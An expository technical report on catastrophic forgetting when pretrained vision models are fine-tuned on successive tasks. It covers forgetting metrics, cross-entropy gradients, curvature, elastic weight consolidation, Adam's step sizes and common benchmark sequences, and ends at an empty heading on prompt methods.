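# Catastrophic forgetting when pretrained vision models are fine-tuned on one task after another, and the role of update size

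## Continual fine-tuning and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to quickly lose much of its earlier ability when it trains on something new. It also affects pretrained vision models, which have already trained on a large general collection of images. Engineers adapt these models to narrower jobs with a shorter second round of training, called fine-tuning. Continual fine-tuning repeats that round for one task after another on the same network, without full access to the images from earlier tasks. A network fine-tuned on cars, then flowers, then aircraft should still tell car models apart at the end, and ideally should still recognise the everyday objects from its original training. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies often avoid the problem by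 retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, which takes a lot of computation.

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After one round of training on the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones. Ratcliff found the same collapse in 1990 in network models of recognition memory. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because people who learn one thing after another forget far less. Lack of room in the network does not explain the loss, because, as van de Ven and colleagues stress, the same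 network learns both tasks when examples of the two alternate during training.

### Backbone and head

Most experiments on pretrained vision models start from a convolutional network or a vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A ViT cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 squares, and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers. It adds one extra vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any square. In each layer, an attention step mixes into each vector a weighted combination of all the others, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three versions in the paper, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 86 million weights. After the last layer, the class token serves as a description of the whole image.

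A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image, and each filter responds wherever the local pattern matches it. Later layers apply further filters to the resulting maps. The usual pretrained example is ResNet-50, one of the residual networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) presented in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. ResNet-50 averages its last maps over all positions to produce a vector of 2,048 numbers. A filter covers only a small neighbourhood at a time, whereas attention connects distant parts of the image from the first layer on.

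Both designs consist of a backbone and a head. The backbone turns an image into a final vector, called the feature vector. The head is the last linear layer. It has one row of weights per class and multiplies each row with the feature vector to produce a raw score for that class, called a logit. Pretraining usually means training on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, or on its superset ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. To fine-tune, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the pretraining head with a new linear one that had a row for each new class. For 20 new classes on a ViT-Base, the new head has 20 × 768 = 15,360 weights, while the backbone has 86 million.

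The split also helps to locate the damage. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) attributes the drop in performance on old tasks to a mismatch between the shared layers, which fine-tuning changes, and the old head, which is not updated and still fits the earlier features. Freezing the backbone and training only new heads avoids this mismatch, but the features are then not adapted to the new tasks.

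### How training moves the weights

A classifier needs probabilities, and the softmax function makes them out of logits. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training then compares these with the correct class $y$ through the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\log p_y$$

which is close to zero when the correct class has a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In the example the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. An image of the latter kind, to whose correct class the model currently gives a low probability, is a poorly predicted example, and it pushes harder on the weights than a well-predicted one.

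Gradient descent turns the loss into a change of the weights. The gradient $g$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises when that weight increases. Training takes a small batch of images, averages their losses, computes the gradient and moves all trainable weights $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales each step. Update size means the distance the weights move, $\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta \rVert$, in one step or over a whole task. With the plain rule above, a gradient of length 5 and a learning rate of 0.001 move the weights by 0.005. Over many steps, the total distance from the starting point can be much smaller than the sum of the steps, because some undo others. Adam, an optimiser common in fine-tuning, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size,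 so a weight with a tiny gradient can move about as far as one with a large gradient. Training only a few weights does not guarantee a small update, because those weights can move a long way.

Nothing in this procedure protects earlier tasks. The loss on a batch of flower images has no term for cars, so gradient descent updates the model to do better on flowers even if it then does worse on cars. The traditional safeguard is a low learning rate, which Li and Hoiem call an indirect way of preserving what the shared layers have learned.

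### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

Suppose the new data are photographs of 200 bird species, split into 10 tasks of 20 species each, and the network trains on the tasks in order. The difficulty of the test depends on what the network must infer. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorts the possibilities into three settings.

In task-incremental learning, the experimenter tells the model which task each test photograph comes from. The model only has to choose among 20 species, so random guessing gets 5% right, and it can keep a separate head for each task. In class-incremental learning, the model isn't told the task and must choose among all species seen so far: 20 after the first task, 40 after the second and 200 at the end, when random guessing gets 0.5% right. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the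 images change. The bird data would fit this setting if every task had 20 new species but the question was always whether the photograph shows a water bird or a land bird, and the model wasn't told at test time which task the photograph came from.

Class-incremental learning is the hardest because the model must find both the right task and the right class within it. A model that picks the right group of 20 species in 70% of cases, and the right species in 90% of those, scores 63%. It must also distinguish species that never appeared in the same task, such as a finch from task 1 and a sparrow from task 7. Results from different settings are therefore not comparable. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) describe the extreme case, in which each task contains a single class and telling the model the task gives away the answer.

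### The accuracy table

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed the method of recording accuracy that most of the field uses. After the model trains on each task, the experimenter tests it on every task and records the accuracies as a row in a table. The table below gives accuracies in percent for an invented model A that trains on three tasks, omitting entries for tasks it has not yet trained on.

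| Model A | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| After task 2 | 80 | 88 | | 84 |
| After task 3 | 66 | 78 | 90 | 78 |

Final accuracy is the mean of the last row: (66 + 78 + 90) / 3 = 78. Average accuracy is the mean of the row means, (90 + 84 + 78) / 3 = 84, so it also reflects how well the model did after earlier tasks. The names vary between papers, which causes confusion. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "average accuracy" for what this report calls final accuracy. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (2026) reports the two numbers as "Last" and "Avg".

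The forgetting measure comes from Chaudhry and colleagues. Write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $k$. Forgetting on an earlier task is its best accuracy so far minus its current accuracy, and the overall figure is the mean over all earlier tasks:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \left( \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j} \right)$$

Model A's score on task 1 has fallen from 90 to 66, a loss of 24 points, and its score on task 2 has fallen from 88 to 78, a loss of 10. The forgetting measure is the average of these losses, 17. It excludes task 3 because the model has only just learned it.

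Now take a model B that learns less from each task but holds on to it.

| Model B | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 82 | | | 82 |
| After task 2 | 81 | 78 | | 79.5 |
| After task 3 | 80 | 78 | 76 | 78 |

Model B's final accuracy is also 78. It forgets 2 points on task 1 and none on task 2, so its average forgetting is 1 point, compared with 17 for model A. Its average accuracy is about 79.8, lower than model A's 84, so a reader who looked only at the two accuracy figures would prefer model A, even though it forgets far more.

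Two training methods can reach nearly the same final accuracy with very different amounts of forgetting. In *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* (2024), Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues trained a ViT on four image datasets in a row. Training only the heads, with the backbone frozen, gave a final accuracy of 62.4% and no forgetting. One form of backbone training gave 62.1% and 20.8 points of forgetting.

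Chaudhry and colleagues deliberately measure forgetting from a task's best earlier accuracy rather than its first. In their example, a task's accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then falls to 0.6 and 0.5 as training continues. The loss is 0.2 when measured from the first value, as in the backward transfer score of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, and 0.3 when measured from the peak, because the model also lost the accuracy it had gained after the first measurement.

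### What the measures miss

A model can have a low forgetting score because it learned little in the first place. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence, the inability to learn a new task, as the gap between the model's score and that of a reference model trained on all the data together. If the reference scored 92 on task 3, model A's intransigence on that task would be 2 points and model B's 16. Forgetting and intransigence reflect the two sides of the stability-plasticity dilemma. Stability is the ability to keep old abilities, plasticity is the ability to learn new ones, and improving one usually worsens the other. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that plain fine-tuning, with no protection against forgetting, does best on intransigence, while methods that limit changes to the weights do worse.

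The forgetting measure has a further flaw in the class-incremental setting. Model A chose among the classes of one task when it was first scored on task 1, but among the classes of three tasks when it was last scored. Some loss is therefore likely even if the backbone never changes. A model that could tell a crow from 19 quite different birds will label some crow photographs "raven" once ravens are added, even if it still separates crows from the original 19 birds as well as before. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) raised a similar objection, that the measure can count ordinary confusion between similar classes as forgetting. The objection is sound, so a positive score alone does not show that features have decayed.

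Small differences in the formula also matter. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* includes the latest accuracy when finding the best one, so an old task that improves from 70 to 75 scores 0 instead of the −5 it would score under the original formula. *Exploring Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Expansions in Vision Transformers for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) defines forgetting as the drop in overall accuracy from one stage to the next. For model A those drops are 6 and 6, which look much milder than 17 because each new task's high accuracy offsets part of the loss on the old ones.

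The table also omits what the model could do before task 1, so a method can score well on the new tasks even if it has badly damaged the pretrained model's performance on everything else. *TASSO* (2026) measures this damage for CLIP, which matches images with text and can therefore classify images from category names alone, without training on the task. Its "zero-shot degradation" is the drop in performance, relative to the original pretrained model, on tasks the model has not yet trained on. For ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues retested the network on ImageNet after fine-tuning.

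Accuracy is also a coarse measure, as Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Gentle Collapse*. If one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.48, just behind a rival at 0.49, and another gives it 0.05, both score zero on that image. In their experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on 100 classes in five tasks. For each test image, they ranked the classes by probability and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (last) to 1 (first). For classes whose accuracy had fallen to exactly 0%, the median score was still 0.65. A random order would give 0.5, so the model retained some knowledge of these classes, but not a great deal. They also cite De Lange and colleagues, who tested models continuously during training and found a sharp temporary drop in accuracy right after each new task begins, which a table with one row per task does not show.

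### Replay, Learning without Forgetting and LoRA

Replay mixes a small set of stored old images, or generated substitutes for them, into the new task's training batches, so the loss includes a term for the old data as well as the new. It is among the most widely used remedies for forgetting, but it requires keeping the old data and training on them again.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), Li and Hoiem's method, needs no old images. Before training on a new task, it runs the new images through the old network and records the old heads' output probabilities. During training, a second loss term penalises the network for departing from those probabilities. Van de Ven and colleagues note that this tends to work well when the old and new images are similar in structure, but is not guaranteed to work well otherwise.

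Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The best-known form is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed for language models in *LoRA*. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W + BA$$

where $W$ stays frozen and only $B$ and $A$ train. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, with $r$, the rank, much smaller than either. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, this means 12,288 trainable weights instead of 589,824, about 2%. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network.

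LoRA's effect on forgetting depends on what happens to $BA$ after training on each task. An engineer who stores a separate $A$ and $B$ for each task can subtract $BA$ to recover $W$, so the pretrained features survive intact. In the class-incremental setting, however, the system must work out which pair to use for each image. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues instead added $BA$ to $W$ permanently at the end of each task, which leaves a single network but carries every change into later tasks. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which a single task can change $W$, but not the size of the change, since doubling every entry of $B$ doubles the change without altering the rank.

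## How one badly predicted image changes the weights

Suppose a network has learned to tell sedans from vans and is now being trained on flowers. Its head has a new third row, for tulips. For the first tulip photograph, it gives "sedan" a probability of 0.90, "van" 0.08 and "tulip" 0.02. One step of gradient descent on this photograph raises the tulip score, but it also makes the network worse at recognising sedans.

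### The error at the logits

Substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit $z_k$ shows how the loss responds to the score of class $k$. The logarithm contributes $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. The $-z_y$ contributes −1 if $k$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise. So

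$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where the label $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Gradient descent moves against this slope, so it raises the correct logit and lowers all the others. The table compares the tulip photograph with another tulip that the network already gets right.

| | Sedan | Van | Tulip (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly predicted image: probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
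| Badly predicted image: error | 0.90 | 0.08 | −0.98 |
| Well-predicted image: probability | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Well-predicted image: error | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

The upward pull on the correct logit, "tulip", is 0.98 for the badly predicted image and 0.10 for the other. The errors for each image add up to zero, so this pull equals the combined downward push on the other classes. For the badly predicted image, nearly all of that push falls on "sedan", the class the network wrongly predicted.

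This error always lies between −1 and 1, as Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) point out in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, but the loss has no upper limit. An image whose correct class has a probability of 0.0002 has a loss of 8.5, compared with 3.9 for the image at 0.02, but their pulls are 0.9998 and 0.98. Past a certain point, a worse prediction adds almost nothing to the pull. However, a mislabelled photograph keeps pulling at nearly full strength until the network has memorised the wrong label.

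### From the head to the backbone

The logit of class $k$ is the product of the head's row $w_k$ and the feature vector $h$, so the gradient for that row is $(p_k - y_k)\,h$. Liu and Chang (2026) derive this formula step by step in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*.

A toy network with two numbers in each feature vector reproduces the table. Its head has the rows (1, 0.5) for sedan, (0.3, −0.5) for van and (−1, 0.7) for tulip. The badly predicted photograph has the features (2, 1), which give logits of 2.5, 0.1 and −1.3. The well-predicted one has the features (−1, 2), a vector of the same length, and logits of 0, −1.3 and 2.4. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the badly predicted photograph changes the sedan row by −0.1 × 0.90 × (2, 1) = (−0.18, −0.09) and the tulip row by about (0.20, 0.10). On that photograph, the tulip logit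 rises by 0.49, the sedan logit falls by 0.45, and the tulip probability goes from 0.02 to 0.05. A step with the same learning rate on the well-predicted photograph raises its tulip logit by 0.05 and its tulip probability by less than one percentage point.

The error also travels back into the backbone. The gradient with respect to the feature vector is the sum of the head's rows, each multiplied by its own error:

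$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, w_k$$

*New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2022) uses the same expression to explain why features shift when new classes arrive. In the toy network, the expression equals (1.90, −0.28) for the badly predicted image and (0.19, −0.04) for the other, so the signal entering the backbone is about ten times as long. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer from output to input, multiplies this signal by factors that depend on the image and the weights but not on the label. The roughly tenfold difference therefore persists down to the earliest layers, although the exact ratio varies from image to image.

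A step against this gradient moves the tulip's features away from the sedan row and towards the tulip row. It also changes the features of other images, including sedans, because the backbone uses the same weights for every image.

### Bias towards recent classes

Every training photograph in the flower task shows a flower, so the label at the sedan logit is always 0 and the error there equals the sedan probability, which is always positive. Each step therefore subtracts a multiple of some flower's feature vector from the sedan row, and without sedan photographs no step adds anything back. The multiple shrinks as the sedan probability falls but never reaches zero.

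How much this harms sedans depends on how similar the features are. A flower with features $h$ changes the sedan logit of an old photograph with features $h_{\text{old}}$ by

$$-\eta\, p_{\text{sedan}}\, (h \cdot h_{\text{old}})$$

which is zero if the two vectors are perpendicular. In the toy network, a sedan photograph with the features (2, 0) points in nearly the same direction as the badly predicted tulip. After the single step on that tulip, and counting only the changes in the head, its sedan probability falls from 0.79 to 0.72.

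Replay reduces this effect but does not remove it. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) notes that a small memory holds few images of each old class, so the old rows are still pushed down more often than up. Their logits shrink, and the model tends to choose new classes. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* calls this task-recency bias and reports that, in the trained head, the newest classes have longer rows and more favourable bias terms (the constants that some heads add to each logit).

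*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) tested how much of the forgetting comes from the head. It penalised changes to important weights throughout the network and compared two ways of training the head. When the loss updated the rows of all classes, accuracy on each task dropped sharply as soon as the next one began, but much of that drop disappeared when the rows of absent classes were frozen. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes other remedies that leave absent classes out of the softmax.

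The head causes only part of the forgetting. In *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks. They replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so the classes no longer competed for probability. With a penalty on weight changes as the only other protection, final accuracy was 7.7%, against 7.3% with the softmax. Even when the model was told which task each image came from, it had lost 58.5 points on earlier tasks, which bias between tasks cannot explain. Accuracy reached 22.7% only when they also limited changes to the old outputs, as in Learning without Forgetting, and this was still far below the 56.2% from training on all the data together.

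Caccia and colleagues traced part of the backbone damage to the start of a new task. The network has not yet learned features for the new classes, so it places their images near and between the clusters of old classes. With ordinary replay, the old classes' features then moved a long way within a few steps. When the researchers removed the old classes from the loss on incoming images but kept them in the loss on replayed images, final accuracy on a five-task sequence with their smallest replay memory rose from 19.7% to 35.6%. They used a small ResNet trained on each image once, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a pretrained network.

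### Distance and curvature

The gradient on the new image fixes how the weights move. What the old task loses depends on the shape of its own loss around the old weights. Write $\theta^*$ for the weights at the end of the old task and $\Delta$ for the whole change since then. For small changes, a Taylor expansion approximates the old loss:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^* + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top H \Delta$$

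Here $g$ is the gradient of the old loss at $\theta^*$, and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian describes curvature, meaning how quickly the slope steepens as the weights move in a given direction. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, assume that training on the old task ran until the gradient was close to zero, so the $g^\top \Delta$ term drops out. The rise in the old loss is then about half the change times the curvature times the change, and it has an upper bound:

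$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top H \Delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lambda_{\max}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Doubling the distance quadruples the bound.

How much the old loss rises depends on which weights move as well as how far they move. Suppose the curvature is 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Moving the second weight five times as far, by 0.5, raises it by only ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125. For that longer step, the bound gives ½ × 100 × 0.25 = 12.5, a hundred times too high.

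Mirzadeh and colleagues expected the bound to be loose in practice because they treated the direction of the new task's update as random. In a space of millions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given steep one. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured the directions and found them far from random. Nearly 10% of the update lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions of the old loss, and random changes to the networks caused negligible forgetting. In the two-weight example, a step of length 0.5 with a tenth of its squared length along the steep weight raises the old loss by 1.36, about eleven times as much as a step of the same length along the flat weight alone.

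The pattern persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text, so similar data cannot fully explain it. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the old training, which leaves weight matrices that act strongly in only a few directions. The old task's curvature and the new task's gradients are both computed through these matrices, so they end up in the same small subspace. Their proof covers only networks without nonlinear steps between layers, but their measurements come from ordinary deep networks. In the same experiments, the approximation's curvature term tracked the actual rise in the old loss, most closely early in the new task, while the gradient term alone captured little of the rise and sometimes predicted a drop.

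Training choices affect both quantities. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on two versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Their "stable" regime used techniques such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate decay and small batches to find flatter minima. Forgetting was 1.6 when they used this regime on both tasks, 4.8 when they used it only on the first, 12.5 when they used it only on the second, and 19.4 when they used it on neither. The flatness of the old solution therefore mattered more than how the second task was trained. They also note that a high learning rate tends to find flatter minima for the current task but moves the weights further from the previous minima.

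Evidence from language models supports the role of curvature at a larger scale. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with a method that minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. In one setting, fine-tuning these models on code caused 80% less forgetting than fine-tuning conventionally pretrained models to the same loss. The flatter models forgot less even though they were no better, and sometimes slightly worse, before fine-tuning. Watts, Li and colleagues caution that low curvature gives no guarantee once the weights have moved beyond the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate.

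Curvature differs greatly between layers in pretrained vision models. *Layers Matter* (Moser, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest curvature of each layer in networks pretrained on ImageNet. In a ResNet-50, it was 3,167 in the first group of convolutional blocks and 23.5 in the head. If the layers are treated as independent, which is only roughly true, the bound for a move of a given length is 135 times higher in the early group than in the head. Curvature varied less in a ViT-B/16, where the highest value, 78.2 in the layer that turns image patches into vectors, was 27 times the lowest.

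### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) turns this account into a training method. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the new task's loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

The penalty pulls each weight $\theta_i$ back toward its old value $\theta^*_i$ with a strength proportional to $F_i$, an entry of the Fisher information, which is computed from the squared gradients of the model's log-probabilities. Near a minimum, $F_i$ approximates the second derivative of the old loss, but it needs only first derivatives, which take much less computation. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Apart from $\lambda$, the penalty is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} \Delta^\top H \Delta$ with the off-diagonal entries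 of $H$ set to zero.

EWC's approximation is exact in the two-weight example because the steep and flat directions run along the weights themselves. It is poor if the valley lies diagonally. Take a Hessian with 50.5 in both diagonal entries and 49.5 elsewhere. The curvature is still 100 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one, but the steep direction now moves both weights by the same amount, and the flat one moves them by opposite amounts. EWC assigns a stiffness of 50.5 to each weight and so treats every direction alike. For a step of 0.5 along the flat direction, its penalty is 6.3, while the loss actually rises by 0.125. For a step of 0.1 along the steep direction, its penalty is 0.25, while the loss rises by 0.5.

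Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on MNIST digits with a different shuffling of the pixels for each task. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier versions. An equal penalty on changes to every weight preserved the first task much better, but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the second task and still remembered the first.

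On a pretrained ViT the ranking reversed. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned only the matrices that compute attention, on ten tasks from ImageNet-R, a collection of 200 classes in styles such as cartoons and graffiti. EWC reached a final accuracy of 64.7% and the equal penalty 76.1%, close to the 77.1% from training on all the data together. Fine-tuning without a penalty reached 10.1%. With the improved classifier that both penalty methods used, it reached 48.9%, which is the fairer comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that the equal penalty did better because it protects the pretrained weights during the first task too. EWC has no Fisher values until the first task is over, and by then the weights have already moved.

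Liu and Chang found another weakness in EWC, which follows from the cross-entropy gradient. When EWC computes the Fisher values from the training labels, each image contributes in proportion to $(p_k - y_k)^2$. By the end of a task, the network predicts most training images well. An image whose correct class has probability 0.90 contributes a factor of only 0.01 at that class's logit, and one at 0.99 contributes 0.0001. The actual curvature there is $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 and 0.0099, so the squared error understates it by factors of nine and about a hundred. The images the network has learned best therefore contribute the least to protecting the weights they rely on. Liu and Chang fix this by reversing the sign of the logits when computing the Fisher values, which makes confidently predicted images count heavily. This method outperformed standard EWC in their tests.

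### How Adam changes the size of the step

With plain gradient descent, a gradient ten times as large moves the weights ten times as far and, by the quadratic estimate, costs the old task a hundred times as much. Adam and its close relative AdamW break this link. For each weight, the Adam update is

$$\Delta \theta = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays at 0.001, the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate. If it stays at 0.01, the ratio is still 1. Multiplying every gradient by ten therefore barely changes the steps. A gradient that keeps switching sign averages out in $\hat m$ but not in $\hat v$, so the weight hardly moves.

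At the first step with a fresh optimiser, every weight with a gradient well above $\epsilon$ moves by the full learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a first step that moves all 86 million weights of a ViT-Base this much has a Euclidean length of about 0.93.

Under Adam, a badly predicted image still affects the direction of the batch's gradient. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 for nine images in a batch of ten, and 0.02 for the other. The nine contribute a total of 0.9 to the gradient and the other contributes 0.98, so if the sizes simply add, one image supplies 52% of the total. Adam rescales the total but doesn't change each image's share. *Policy Gradient with Adaptive Entropy Annealing for Continual Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different loss, a policy gradient, under which the same image would supply about 2%.

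The cancellation is also incomplete when gradients change suddenly. At the usual settings, $\hat m$ averages over roughly the last ten steps and $\hat v$ over roughly the last thousand. If a steady gradient becomes ten times larger and stays there, Adam's steps are about five times their normal size twenty steps later, because $\hat v$ has not caught up. Switching to a new task can cause such a jump in step size if the optimiser keeps its running averages from the previous task.

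Adam can also turn very small gradients into a major source of forgetting, as Han, Song and Park showed in experiments on language models in *A Deafening Silence* (2026). The head of a language model has one row per token (a word or piece of a word), so its tens of thousands of tokens correspond to the classes in a vision model. When a language model trains on Korean text, many English tokens never appear as the correct answer. Like the sedan row during the flower task, their rows receive only downward pushes, which are tiny but almost always in the same direction. Adam divides each push by its own size, so the rows move at close to the full learning rate.

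Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time to find which ones caused the forgetting. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five models and did not impair learning of the new text. Freezing the same number of weights in the layers between input and output reduced it by 0.4% to 12.3%. They then raised $\epsilon$ to 0.0001 for the output layer alone, which cuts the steps of weights with typical output-layer gradients to less than a thousandth of their former size. This reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% in seven of the eight models they tested, which ranged from 160 million to 12 billion weights. The smallest model collapsed at its best learning rate and benefited only at lower ones. Attempts to repair the rows after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting.

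Where the forgetting occurred depended on the data. On English instruction data, which contained little new vocabulary, freezing the whole output layer in two of the models removed only 2.7% and 0.3% of the forgetting. The same gradient formula applies to the absent classes of an image classifier, but a classifier's output layer usually has hundreds of rows instead of tens of thousands, and Han and colleagues ran no experiments on images.

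## The test sequences and the frozen-network baseline

Most test sequences for continual fine-tuning start as ordinary image datasets. An experimenter shuffles the classes and cuts the list into one group per task, usually for class-incremental learning. Five sequences in common use have these sizes:

| Sequence | Content | Classes | Images | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | Small photographs of everyday things | 100 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 10 of 10 classes |
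| Split ImageNet-R | Drawings, graffiti and other renditions | 200 | 24,000 training, 6,000 test | 5 of 40, 10 of 20 or 20 of 10 |
| Split CUB-200 | Bird species | 200 | 11,788 in total | 10 of 20 |
| Split Food-101 | Dishes | 101 | 75,750 training, 25,250 test | 10 |
| CLRS | Land seen from above | 25 | 15,000 in total | 5 of 5 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced Split ImageNet-R in *DualPrompt*. It has an average of about 120 training images per class, though the number varies a lot. A single class can include cartoons, origami and photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, so a small replay memory represents it badly. The best replay method in their tests reached 55.5% accuracy with 1,000 stored images and 66.7% with 5,000, about a fifth of the training set.

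Other sequences change more than the classes. *CODA-Prompt* (Smith, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) splits DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches and paintings, into five tasks of 69 classes. The 5-datasets sequence uses a whole dataset for each of its five tasks, including handwritten digits, house numbers and clothing. CORe50 shows the same 50 objects in 11 settings. The model trains on eight settings in turn and is tested on the other three, so CORe50 is a domain-incremental test.

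The shuffle also affects the score because classes differ in difficulty. Smith and colleagues averaged over several shuffles, and they suspect this is why DualPrompt scored 71.3% on ten-task ImageNet-R in their tests, compared with 68.1% in the original paper.

### Overlap with the pretraining data

Nearly all of these experiments start from ViT-B/16, the ViT-Base model that splits images into 16-pixel squares. Two pretrained versions are common. One was trained only on ImageNet-21k, and the other was trained further on the 1,000 classes of the smaller ImageNet. Papers often describe either one simply as a pretrained ViT-B/16.

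Both versions were already trained on many of the classes that the sequences present as new. ImageNet-21k covers most everyday objects and many bird species. Every class in ImageNet-R is also an ImageNet class, so the second version has learned to tell those 200 classes apart in photographs. Split ImageNet-R therefore mostly tests whether that version can recognise the same classes in unfamiliar styles.

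Because pretraining sets usually include ImageNet, Wang and colleagues offered Split ImageNet-R as a relatively fair alternative to splitting ImageNet itself. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, wanted test data that differed more from the pretraining data. They added 200 classes each from ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, whose images are hard for ImageNet models, 300 classes from OmniBenchmark, and 50 from VTAB, ten from each of five datasets. These additions only partly solve the problem of overlap with the pretraining data, because ImageNet-A's categories also come from ImageNet.

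Overlap matters because it affects how well the pretrained features transfer. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ostapenko and colleagues that replayed stored features instead of images. Features from an ImageNet model transferred well to Split CIFAR-100 and less well to a dataset of car models. A model can therefore do well on some of these sequences even if its backbone learns nothing from them.

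### Prompt methods

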